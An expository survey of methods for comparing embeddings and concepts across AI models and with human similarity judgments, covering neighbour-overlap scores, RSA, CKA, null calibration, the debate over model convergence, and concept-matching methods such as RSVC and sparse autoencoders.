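Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2022), in *Embedding Comparator*, describe an interactive tool they built to compare two models, or one model before and after further training. For each item, the tool lists the $k$ items with the closest embeddings in one model, makes the same list for the other model, and measures how much the lists overlap. If $N_1(w)$ and $N_2(w)$ are the lists for item $w$, its local neighbourhood similarity is

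$$\text{LNS}(w) = \frac{|N_1(w) \cap N_2(w)|}{|N_1(w) \cup N_2(w)|}.$$

This is the Jaccard similarity of the two lists, the same calculation as IoU with neighbours in place of pixels. It is 0 if the lists have nothing in common and 1 if they contain the same items. By default, $k$ is 50, and users can measure closeness by straight-line distance or cosine similarity.

Suppose that $k$ is 5 and that two models have these neighbours for "dog":

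| | Five nearest neighbours of "dog" |
|---|---|
| Model A | Wolf, fox, cat, horse, sheep |
| Model B | Wolf, fox, cat, lead, kennel |

The lists share three items and contain 5 + 5 − 3 = 7 different items between them, so the similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. The items they don't share suggest that model A groups dogs with other animals, while model B also groups them with things that appear beside dogs in photographs. The score doesn't depend on the order of each list or on the distances, so it would be the same if the wolf were model A's closest neighbour and model B's fifth closest.

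The numbers in two models' embeddings can't be compared directly. In the earlier two-number example, the dog was at (0.9, 0.1), the wolf at (0.8, 0.2) and the canoe at (0.1, 0.9). Suppose another model puts them at (−0.1, 0.9), (−0.2, 0.8) and (−0.9, 0.1). Every number is different, but the second map is the first one turned by 90 degrees, and the wolf is the dog's nearest neighbour in both. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that even training the same model twice on the same data gives different numbers, because training starts from random numbers.

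One way to compare two spaces is to rotate one until it fits the other as closely as possible, which is called Procrustes alignment. Comparing lists of each item's nearest neighbours makes this unnecessary, because the lists contain item names rather than coordinates. The two spaces can therefore have different numbers of dimensions or come from models that process different kinds of input.

### What users did with the tool

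Boggust and colleagues interviewed 13 people who used embeddings in fields such as machine learning, computational biology and the digital humanities. Eleven of them compared embeddings by looking at the nearest neighbours of items they chose. They worried that they would miss surprises if they looked only at items they already expected to differ, and that other researchers would accuse them of cherry-picking. Many also used t-SNE, which flattens an embedding space into a picture, but its output changes with the settings and the random starting point. One interviewee had stopped using it because "you can tease apart whatever you want from t-SNE". Their tool scores every item and shows the most and least similar ones first, so users don't have to guess where to look.

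In one case study, a researcher compared word embeddings before and after training them further to classify film reviews. The neighbours of "bore" changed from words like "bears" and "carry" to words like "dull" and "waste". The numbers 2 to 4 moved towards negative words and 6 to 9 towards positive ones, presumably because reviewers rate films out of ten.

A second case study compared embeddings trained on English books from different decades. The tool quickly found known changes of meaning, such as the shift of "gay" from "happy" to "homosexual". Similarity scores centred on 0.40 between the 1950s and 1990s, and on 0.18 between the 1800s and 1990s. These scores don't directly measure how much English changed, because words would also have somewhat different neighbours in two models trained on books from the same decade. Comparing two such models would show how much of the difference is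 noise.

In the third case study, one space came from written descriptions of emoji and the other from their raw pixels. Most emoji had similarity scores between 0 and 0.10. The baseball was close to other sports in the description space and to white, round things in the pixel space. Its two lists of 50 neighbours shared only the soccer ball, which gives a similarity of 1/99, or about 0.01.

Boggust and colleagues then had 15 people compare the book embeddings from the 1800s and 1990s, using the tool for half of the session and a programming notebook for the other half. The notebook came with code for plotting the spaces and listing neighbours. The averages were:

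| | Tool | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first insight | 1 min 16 s | 8 min 13 s |
| Insights | 10.7 | 4.1 |
| Theories about their causes | 1.7 | 0.3 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The researchers counted "insights" from recordings, defining an insight as any remark that an item or group of items was similar or different in a meaningful way. They did not test whether the insights were correct, so the results are good evidence that the tool speeds up exploration, but not that its users reach more accurate conclusions. One participant independently wrote code for a similar overlap score in the notebook, which suggests that the idea is intuitive, but the code was too slow for more than 40 words.

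### Putting human judgments on one side

None of these studies compared a model with people. But the calculation needs only a list of neighbours for each item, which human judgments can provide. The easiest way to get this list is to sort the item's row in a human similarity matrix. In the earlier odd-one-out example, the dog's similarity was 0.90 to the wolf, 0.15 to the lorry and 0.05 to the canoe, so its neighbours are the wolf, the lorry and the canoe, in that order.

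Researchers can also fit a space to people's judgments and treat it like a second model's embeddings. The 66-dimensional model that Hebart and colleagues fitted to the THINGS judgments can be used this way, although some neighbours will then depend on the fitted model's assumptions.

Neighbour lists are sensitive to noise in the human data because a small change in similarity can swap the fifth and sixth items. In the same odd-one-out example, the dog and the wolf were equally similar to the canoe, so the choice of its second neighbour would be arbitrary. To find out how much the noise matters, a researcher can estimate a noise ceiling from the overlap between lists made from two random halves of the participants.

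Nearest-neighbour lists can capture a little of the asymmetry that Tversky found in human similarity judgments. A penguin's list may include a sparrow because few birds are much like a penguin. But the sparrow has many closer neighbours, so its list may not include the penguin.

### Reading similarities from embeddings or asking for ratings

A researcher can get similarities from the model by computing distances between its embeddings, if its internal values are available. The researcher can also ask the model to rate how similar each pair of items is, as in a psychology experiment. This works even for models available only through a chat window or a programming interface.

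Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, compared both kinds of similarity with human ratings. The human data came from eight people who had rated how related the words in each of 2,211 pairs were, using 67 words for common objects. The team asked language models for the same ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. For some older models, they used the cosine similarity between embeddings. They then averaged the ratings for each group and correlated the ranks of the pairs:

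| Model | Source of similarities | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ratings | 0.740 |
| GPT-4 | Ratings | 0.696 |
| GloVe | Embeddings | 0.643 |
| GPT-3.5 | Ratings | 0.456 |
| Ada | Embeddings | 0.437 |
| BERT | Embeddings | 0.188 |

GloVe, a far simpler model than GPT-4o, builds word embeddings from counts of which words occur near each other. For pairs within a category, such as two animals, it matched people slightly better than GPT-4o did (0.801 against 0.781). GPT-4o's advantage came from pairs in different categories, where it scored 0.598 and GloVe scored 0.485. But even models that matched people well overall tended to rate cross-category pairs like "cow" and "phone" close to zero, while people made finer distinctions among them. If many ratings are tied near zero, the order of an item's neighbour list is arbitrary after the items from its own category.

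GPT-4o's correlation of 0.740 with the average of the eight people's ratings is higher than the correlation between any two of those people, which ranged from 0.363 to 0.654. An average of eight people's ratings is less noisy than one person's, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4o is more human than they are. Given the median correlation of 0.504 between two people, one person's ratings should correlate with the average of the other seven at about 0.66. GPT-4o therefore predicts the average somewhat better than a typical participant would.

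GPT-4o was much worse at reproducing the differences between people. Ogg and colleagues ran the task 24 times with invented identities such as "Ms. Olson", and the model's ratings were far more uniform than the human ones. Removing the identities raised its correlation with the human average to 0.758. The best match between a single run of a model and a single person was 0.633, which is within the range for pairs of people.

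How similar a model's ratings are to human judgments also depends on how the researcher obtains the ratings. When GPT-4o rated pairs of photographs, its ratings correlated at 0.606 with distances in the space fitted to THINGS judgments. When it first described each photograph and then rated the descriptions, the correlation was 0.653. The correlation was highest, at 0.686, when it rated only the objects' names, even though the human judgments were of pictures.

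Sanders and colleagues used both ratings and embeddings in their study of 360 photographs of rocks. After averaging by rock type, they found that ratings from models that process images and text usually correlated best with human ratings. Distances between embeddings from CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, came next, followed by those from image classifiers. But no model was tested both ways, so the differences may come from the models rather than from whether the study used ratings or embeddings.

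Sanders and colleagues also argue that correlating whole similarity matrices can understate agreement. Two people might both judge rocks by colour and grain size, but their similarity ratings will differ if one gives more weight to colour and the other to grain size. Neighbour lists have the same problem. They therefore fitted an eight-dimensional space to each model's similarities, rotated it and stretched its dimensions to match the human space, and compared the dimensions one by one. GPT-4o's space correlated with the human one at 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess, but at only 0.32 for red-green hue. With ten dimensions instead of eight, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80, so GPT-4o's ratings contained information about hue that the eight-dimensional space had left out.

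Embeddings and ratings measure different things. An embedding may contain information that the model never uses in its answers. A rating is an answer, but the model may have learned from text how people tend to rate things without using the same similarities in other tasks. A study that uses only one of these measures should limit its conclusions to what that measure can show.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

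Two unrelated neighbour lists will still share some items. With $n$ items in the set, a randomly chosen item has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being in a given item's list. The other list contains $k$ items, so the expected number of shared neighbours is

$$k \times \frac{k}{n-1} = \frac{k^2}{n-1}.$$

The chance level therefore depends heavily on the size of the set:

| Items | Neighbours per list | Expected shared neighbours | Approximate chance similarity |
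|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 50 | 0.42 | 0.004 |
| 1,854 | 50 | 1.35 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 50 | 25 | 0.33 |
| 55 | 5 | 0.46 | 0.05 |

The Embedding Comparator's case studies used about 6,000 items, so a similarity of 0.33 would be about 80 times the chance level. With 101 items and the same $k$, that similarity would be no better than chance. Human similarity data often cover only a few dozen or a few hundred items, so comparisons that use them need a much smaller $k$ than the default.

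A model can also beat chance by knowing only broad categories. Suppose a set of 101 objects includes a dog and 20 other animals, and $k$ is 5. Two random lists for the dog would have an expected similarity of about 0.03. If both lists contained only animals but were otherwise random, the expected similarity would be about 0.14. That is about five times the chance level, but it wouldn't show that the model agreed with people about which animals are most like a dog.

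The choice of $k$ also determines what kind of agreement the score measures. In the embeddings of historical books, Boggust and colleagues found that the word "que" had similar neighbours across the twentieth century when $k$ was 12, because both models had a small cluster of French words. When $k$ was 100, words for days and months stood out as stable. A researcher who tries only one value of $k$ could miss one of these patterns.

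### Scores for a whole set of items

Local neighbourhood similarity gives each item its own score, which helps with finding interesting cases. To compare many models, researchers usually want one number per pair of models. Mutual k-nearest neighbours, or mutual k-NN, divides the number of shared neighbours by $k$ and averages over all items:

$$\text{mutual } k\text{-NN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_1(i)\cap N_2(i)|}{k}.$$

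In the example with the dog, three shared neighbours out of five contribute 0.60 to this average, while the Jaccard similarity is 0.43. The chance level for the average is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,024 items. The average approaches 1 as $k$ approaches the size of the set, because each list then contains almost every item.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between all pairs of items, not only the closest ones. The researcher makes a table of these distances for each system, then correlates the two tables, usually by rank. This works for any two systems for which such a table can be made, including systems that produce similar tables by different mechanisms. Ogg and colleagues used RSA to compare models' ratings with people's.

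Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts from embeddings. In its simplest form, the researcher subtracts the average embedding from each item's embedding and makes a table of dot products, which are large and positive for items that lie in similar directions from the average. If $K$ and $L$ are the two models' tables, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

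This is the cosine similarity between the tables. It includes the entries on the diagonal, which compare each item with itself.

RSA and CKA are global measures because all pairs contribute, and they can disagree completely with a local measure. Suppose people and a model arrange six objects along a line:

| | Dog | Wolf | Canoe | Kayak | Lorry | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
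| **Model** | 10 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 0 | 1 |

Each object has the same nearest neighbour in both arrangements, so mutual k-NN is 1 when $k$ is 1. But people place the boats near the lorry and the bus, while the model places them near the animals. RSA gives a rank correlation of only 0.24.

RSA can also be high when mutual k-NN is low. Suppose people and a model both separate 20 animals from 20 vehicles. Every animal is 10 units from every vehicle, and distances within each group vary randomly between 1 and 2. The correlation between the two tables of distances would be above 0.99, because nearly all the variation comes from the gap between the groups. With five neighbours, mutual k-NN would be only about 0.26, the level expected if each item's neighbours were picked at random from its own group. A researcher could use RSA here to test whether a model distinguishes animals from vehicles, but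 should use mutual k-NN to test whether the same animals are close together for the model and for people.

### Null calibration

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some of these scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of values in each embedding. When random embeddings have many more dimensions than there are items, almost any two of them are nearly at right angles. Each item is then similar only to itself, so both models' tables have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else, and CKA gives them a high score. In tests with unrelated random embeddings, CKA approached 0.8, while mutual k-NN and RSA stayed below 0.1. RSA avoids most of the problem because it doesn't use the diagonal.

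The other cause is depth, the number of layers. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 384 pairs, and the best of 384 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 50. Comparisons with people have the same problem whenever a researcher picks the layer that best fits the human data.

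Null calibration corrects for both causes by measuring what the same procedure finds when there is no real match:

1. Compute the score for the real data, including the search for the best layers.
2. Shuffle the items in one model, so that the dog's embedding might be paired with the other model's embedding of a canoe. Use the same shuffle for every layer, repeat the whole search, and record the highest score.
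3. Do this at least 200 times and find the threshold, $\tau$, that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1.

If $s$ is the real score, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A CKA of 0.60 would become 0.20 with a threshold of 0.50, and 0 with a threshold of 0.65. The shuffles are quick, since a full comparison of two models takes a few seconds on an old graphics card.

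The same procedure works if one of the two matrices is a human similarity matrix. Ordinary shuffling tests whether the model and people agree at all, so a model that only separates animals from vehicles would pass. Shuffling items only within each category would test for agreement beyond that distinction.

### Do models converge, and on what?

So far, researchers have mainly used null calibration in a dispute about whether models are becoming more alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that they are, even when some learn from images and others from text. They proposed that models are converging on a shared statistical picture of reality, and named the idea after Plato's theory that the things we see reflect an ideal reality. To test this, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then used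 mutual k-NN with 10 neighbours to measure whether the two models placed the same items close together. The overlap was greater for language models that were better at predicting text.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which make 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity was correlated with the language model's ability, before and after calibration:

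| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for self-similarity | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Distance after Procrustes alignment | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in the global measures mostly disappeared, while the trend in local neighbours hardly changed. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They also tried a version of CKA that is sensitive to exact distances between very close items. For most pairs of models, agreement on this measure was no higher than chance, so the convergence on neighbours did not extend to how close those neighbours were.

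The models did have some global similarity, since all 204 pairs were significantly more similar than chance on CKA as well. But calibrated CKA didn't rise steadily as the language models improved. This result weakens the original hypothesis less than it may seem to, because, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out, Huh and colleagues had themselves reported only a "very weak trend" with CKA. A very weak trend is compatible with the raw correlation of 0.86, since a score can rise consistently but by very little.

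*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that comparing mutual k-NN with CKA changes two things at once. Mutual k-NN is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on the size of the similarities. The difference between their results could therefore come from either property.

To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. A tree for $n$ items has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. After null calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mutual k-NN scores.

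You and colleagues then made both measures stricter by giving less credit for a shared neighbour or link if the models disagreed about its length. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the two lengths, each relative to the typical distances in its own model, the credit is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_1-\log D_2|}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\tau$ sets the tolerance and has nothing to do with the threshold in null calibration. If the lengths differ by 10%, the credit is 0.91 when $\tau$ is 1, 0.39 when it is 0.1, and almost zero when it is 0.01. The table shows how much of the original score remained, and the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its score within each family of models:

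| Tolerance | Score left, neighbours | Score left, tree | Correlation with size, neighbours | Correlation with size, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The scores had to fall because a stricter rule always gives less credit. The weaker correlation with size is more informative, since lowering every score by the same proportion wouldn't change the correlation. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on exact distances.

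Their evidence about distances is stronger than their evidence about global structure. If all distances are different, the minimum spanning tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree, so we should expect a high correlation with mutual k-NN. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) found that the overlap between trees mostly repeats the overlap between nearest neighbours. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but the paper did not establish that larger models share more of them. It is therefore still unclear whether models are converging on any global structure.

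Even the local trend depends on the data. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number of items from 1,024 to a million and found that the trend became much weaker. The ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a dog may be other animals in a small collection, but in a huge one they may all be dogs of the same breed in similar poses, and a caption may not mention the breed or pose. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. But a vision model and a language model are still much less similar to each other than two models that process the same kind of input.

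### Why convergence between models isn't similarity to people

Both sides of this dispute compare models only with other models, so neither shows that models are becoming more like people. Huh and colleagues mention similarity to the brain as further support, but *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that they discuss it only briefly. Models could converge on an arrangement that is useful for predicting text or recognising images but differs from the human one.

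We can't infer how similar a model is to people from its similarity to a second model and that model's similarity to people. Suppose that model A shares three of a dog's five nearest neighbours with model B, and that model B shares three of five with people. If only one neighbour is in both sets of three, and A and people share no neighbours outside B's five, then A shares just one of five with people.

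We might expect some similarity because people wrote the text and took most of the photographs that models learn from, and chose what to describe. Ramidi and Scharp argue that models may share a common structure because all their data come from human conditions on Earth, rather than because they capture a fundamental level of reality. If so, models may be converging partly on human habits, but measuring that requires human judgments.

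The studies with human judgments offer some support. In Ogg and colleagues' experiment with words, the correlation with human ratings rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to GPT-4o, but Llama 3, with 8 billion adjustable values, scored 0.586, well above the much larger GPT-3.5. Sanders and colleagues found that larger models generally matched human ratings of rocks better, with notable exceptions. All of these models are old, and 67 words and 360 rocks are a small sample of what people can compare. A stronger test would use a large human dataset such as THINGS and many recent models, with null calibration for the choice of layer and a noise ceiling from the human judgments.

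## Comparing the concepts inside the two representations

Global scores such as RSA and CKA give one number for how much two representations have in common, but don't show what they share. Mahner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between the similarity tables of people and VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. A network that grouped objects by colour and shape could get such a score, because things of the same kind often look alike. So could a network that grouped objects by kind, but less consistently than people do.

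To tell these cases apart, researchers split each representation into concepts and compare them one at a time. For example, they check how strongly each object counts as "animal-related" for people and for the model. This approach combines explanation-based and representation-based methods. It covers a whole collection of items, as neighbour lists do, and identifies what a judgment relied on, as a saliency map does for a single image.

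### Learning dimensions from odd-one-out choices

*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) introduced a way to find the properties behind people's odd-one-out choices. Each object gets a list of numbers, one for each property, or dimension. The similarity of two objects is their dot product, which multiplies their numbers dimension by dimension and adds up the results. If $x_i$, $x_j$ and $x_k$ are the lists for three objects, the chance that someone picks $k$ as the odd one out is

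$$p(k) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}.$$

Suppose that there are only three dimensions:

| | Animal | Transport | Wooden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Horse | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Canoe | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The similarity is 1.8 for the dog and the horse, 1.2 for the horse and the canoe, and 0 for the dog and the canoe. According to the formula, 58% of people would pick the canoe as the odd one out, 32% the dog and 10% the horse. If we delete the transport dimension, the canoe's share rises to 75%, so transport was the reason to group the canoe with the horse.

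The numbers start out random, and an algorithm adjusts them until the formula predicts people's choices as well as possible. Two constraints make the result readable. No number can be negative, so dimensions can't cancel each other out, and most numbers have to be close to zero, because a few properties are usually enough to describe an object. Without these constraints the dimensions would be arbitrary, since rotating the space changes the numbers without changing the dot products.

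The 2019 paper describes this as combining the two classic accounts of similarity. Objects have positions in a space, as in Shepard's account, but are similar when they share properties, as in Tversky's. The combination leaves out Tversky's asymmetry because a dot product is the same in either order.

### A vision network's dimensions and people's

Mahner and colleagues treated VGG-16 like a participant in the experiment. For each set of three photographs, they counted the pair whose activations in the network's second-to-last layer had the largest dot product as the most similar. This gave them 20 million simulated choices about 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. They then applied *VICE* (2022) both to these choices and to the 4.7 million human ones. VICE starts with more dimensions than it needs and discards those that apply to too few objects. It kept 70 dimensions for the network's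 choices and 68 for the human ones.

The team matched each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated most strongly with it. The best pair correlated at 0.80, and the correlations for the other pairs declined gradually. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of its similarity to people, so the overall score of 0.55 didn't come from a handful of shared concepts.

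Two experts then rated each dimension as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Human dimensions were mainly semantic, such as "food-related", while VGG-16's were more often mixed or visual, such as "round" or "green". Four other networks also leaned visual, though one of them, CLIP, did so less strongly. The team also deleted dimensions one at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. These were mainly semantic for people, and visual or mixed for VGG-16. In a sizable share of cases, people and VGG-16 picked the same odd one out for different reasons.

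The network's dimensions looked convincing on their own, because heatmaps and computer-generated images generally fitted the labels that people gave the dimensions. But comparing an animal-related dimension with its human counterpart showed that the network gave some animals very low values and gave high values to cages and mesh. Checking the dimension only against its own top-scoring images would have missed this.

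These results concern similarity judgments, which people make after recognising the objects. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that human recognition may rely mainly on visual properties. If so, the network could resemble people more in how it recognises a dog than in how it compares a dog with a canoe.

### Language models' dimensions

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the same task to two models that could answer questions directly. GPT-3.5 received the objects' names and descriptions, while Gemini Pro Vision received the pictures. Each model made about 4.7 million judgments on the same sets of three objects that people had seen, drawn from a total of 1,854. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the 66 that Hebart and colleagues had found for people.

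| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own new choices that the dimensions predict | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling for these predictions | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |
| Dimensions needed per object | 3 to 8 | 2 to 10 | 7 to 13 |

The first two rows show how well the dimensions summarise each system's own choices, not how human those choices are. The third row compares the models with people. Its cut-off is lenient, because two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variation. The last row shows how many dimensions per object were needed to predict choices nearly as well as all 66. By this measure, people took more properties into account than either model.

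Matching dimensions also showed that the models grouped some concepts differently from people. People had one dimension for things related to fluids, which Gemini split into fluids and containers. Gemini also merged the human dimensions for "animal-related" and "disgusting" into one for insects. GPT-3.5 separated wild animals from livestock, and frozen treats from hot drinks. Neither model had the human dimensions for red and black.

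GPT-3.5's lack of colour dimensions may come from the experiment rather than the model, because a description of an object often omits the colour of the one in the photograph. Du and colleagues found that more detailed descriptions of each image made the model's choices more like people's. But Gemini saw the photographs and still had no dimensions for specific colours. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words, and the models trained only on text failed to match people on features tied to the senses and movement.

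Both models had more semantic dimensions than people did, so the same human choices look mainly semantic compared with an image classifier's and rather visual compared with a language model's. Claims that a model is "too visual" or "too semantic" are therefore clearer when they compare the model directly with people instead of with another model.

Du and colleagues also tested whether it matters that these dimensions come from a model's choices instead of its embeddings. For Qwen2-VL, which processes images and text, similarities from its choices correlated with human ones at 0.70, compared with 0.42 for similarities from its embeddings. However, the embeddings came from the part of the model that processes images, while the choices also involved the part that processes language. For Llama 3.1, which processes only text, the two correlations were much closer, at 0.51 and 0.49.

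### Predicting one model's concepts from another's

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, start from a model's activations instead of its choices. Their method, RSVC, compares two vision models on one category of images at a time, such as barbells:

1. Collect the photographs that the first model labels "barbell", cut them into patches, and record the activations of one layer for every patch. Split this table of activations, $A_1$, into two smaller tables so that $A_1 \approx U_1W_1$. Each row of $W_1$ is a concept, and each column of $U_1$ shows how strongly one concept is present in each patch. Do the same for the second model.
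2. Pool the patches from both models, run both models on all of them, and recalculate the strength of every concept. The two models now have scores for the same images.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the first model's concept strengths, $U_1$, from the second model's activations, $A_2$, using as few neurons as possible.
4. Correlate the predicted strengths with the real ones. A correlation near 1 means that the second model contains the information in that concept, and a correlation near 0 means that the regression couldn't find it.
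5. Repeat the prediction in the other direction.

The result can depend on which representation is used to predict the other. A model that distinguishes dog breeds could probably predict another model's general "dog" concept, but a model that treats all dogs alike couldn't predict a "husky" concept.

To check the method, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two models to identify birds and added pink squares to some of the photographs. For the first model, the square appeared on 70% of photographs of one species, the common eider, so it helped identify that species. For the second, it appeared on half the photographs of every species, so it didn't help. Both models were about 34% accurate on test photographs, but the second model's activations could not predict the first model's pink-square concept (the correlation was about 0). They still predicted two of the first model's other concepts well.

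The method also found naturally occurring differences between models. One convolutional network had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. A regression on a transformer's activations predicted this concept poorly, giving values that were too high for weight plates and too low for people near gym equipment. Most concepts in the tested pairs of models had a correlation above 0.6, but a few were important to one model's decisions and hard to predict from the other model.

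A low correlation matters only if the concept affects the model's output. To test this, Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced a concept's real strengths with the predicted ones and ran the rest of the network. The network's answers changed more when the concept was important and poorly predicted, and changed little when it was unimportant. A high correlation is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the information the regression found.

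RSVC compares models with models. To compare a model with people, researchers would first need human scores for the same patches. They could ask people to rate how clearly each patch shows hands lifting a weight, then try to predict these ratings from the model's activations. To predict the model's concepts from human data, they would need rich enough data, such as brain recordings or dimensions learned from people's odd-one-out choices about the patches. Both predictions would need a noise ceiling. Researchers can't replace a concept in a person's head, but they could edit the hands out of a photograph and check whether this changes people's judgments and the model's in the same way.

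### Matching longer lists of concepts

RSVC extracts ten concepts per category, but a sparse autoencoder can extract thousands from a model at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to convert a model's activations into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero for any given input, and then rebuild the activations from that list. Ideally, each position in the list, called a feature, stands for one concept. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* found that an input's nearest neighbours in two models usually overlap more when calculated from these lists instead of the original embeddings, especially if one model processes images and the other text.

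Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, point out that researchers have used "concept alignment" for two different properties. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two models' activations for the same image. Each model has an encoder, $E$, that turns activations into a list of concepts, and a decoder, $D$, that turns the list back into activations. The two properties are

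$$\text{translation: } D_2(E_1(x_1)) \approx x_2$$

$$\text{concept consistency: } E_1(x_1) \approx E_2(x_2).$$

Translation means that the first model's concepts are enough to rebuild the second model's activations. Concept consistency means that the same positions are active in both lists, so if position 12 stands for "dog" in one, it also stands for "dog" in the other.

If each encoder and decoder worked perfectly, and a decoder could never turn two different lists into the same activations, translation would work if and only if the lists matched. Sparse autoencoders don't meet these conditions. Suppose the first encoder marks dogs at position 12 and the second at position 40. The second decoder can learn to produce "dog" from either position, so translation works even though the lists don't match.

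Each property can also hold for every image or only for the collection as a whole. The collection-level version is useful when researchers have no matched pairs, such as photographs with their captions, but it allows incorrect matches between concepts. If dogs and cats are equally common in a collection, a method that matches only overall frequencies could pair one model's "dog" with the other's "cat".

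Dhimoila and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on three vision models with different goals. They tested whether concepts that identified objects for one model also did so for another, and whether removing a concept had the same specific effect in both. Perfect transfer would score about 1:

| Training goal, in addition to rebuilding activations | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
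| None | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Concept consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Both, but only for the collection as a whole | 0.143 | 0.000 |
| Both, with matched pairs for 1 in 100 images | 0.732 | 0.795 |

Neither property reliably produced the other. Matching only the collection as a whole failed, but using a small number of matched pairs worked. A translation score of about 0.14 is effectively zero, because it comes entirely from one of the five tests behind the score, and even unconnected autoencoders did well on that test. Some of the zeros for concept consistency may not be exact, since the team set some results to zero when they fell below a threshold.

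They also asked eight colleagues and relatives to judge the matches. In each of 2,063 trials, a participant saw the images that most activated a feature in one model and chose which of two sets from another model fitted better. Guessing would pick the supposed match 50% of the time. Participants picked it 51.7% of the time for autoencoders trained separately, 58.6% for features with low alignment scores and 66.5% for features with high ones. Participants therefore agreed more often with matches that had higher scores, but even for these they chose the other set about a third of the time.

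The distinction between translation and concept consistency also applies to comparisons with people. If researchers can predict human similarity judgments from a model's activations, they have shown something like translation. To show that the model divides the world into the same concepts as people do, they would have to match the concepts too.

### Neurons that respond to the same words

In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) start with a word and look for the neurons that detect it. For "cat", they give a language model 400 sentences about cats and 1,000 about other things. They score each neuron on how well its activity separates the two sets, and count it as an "expert" on cats if it scores above 0.5 (chance would be about 0.29). The similarity of two words is the overlap between their sets of experts, calculated the same way as local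 neighbourhood similarity.

The researchers compared these overlaps with human similarity judgments for 1,000 pairs of words. The rank correlation was 0.70 for a model with 70 million parameters, 0.77 for one with a billion and 0.79 for one with 12 billion. Agreement between people was 0.84. The model figures are for the best of five cut-offs for what counts as an expert, so they may be slightly too high.

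Similarities based on the same models' word embeddings never correlated with human judgments above 0.25. The comparison was unfair, because each embedding came from a single word while the expert neurons were identified using hundreds of sentences. GloVe's simple word embeddings did far better in Ogg and colleagues' study, though that study used different words. A later version of the work, *ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina, 2026), adds sentence embeddings and sparse autoencoder features to the comparison and reports that expert neurons match human judgments significantly better than either.

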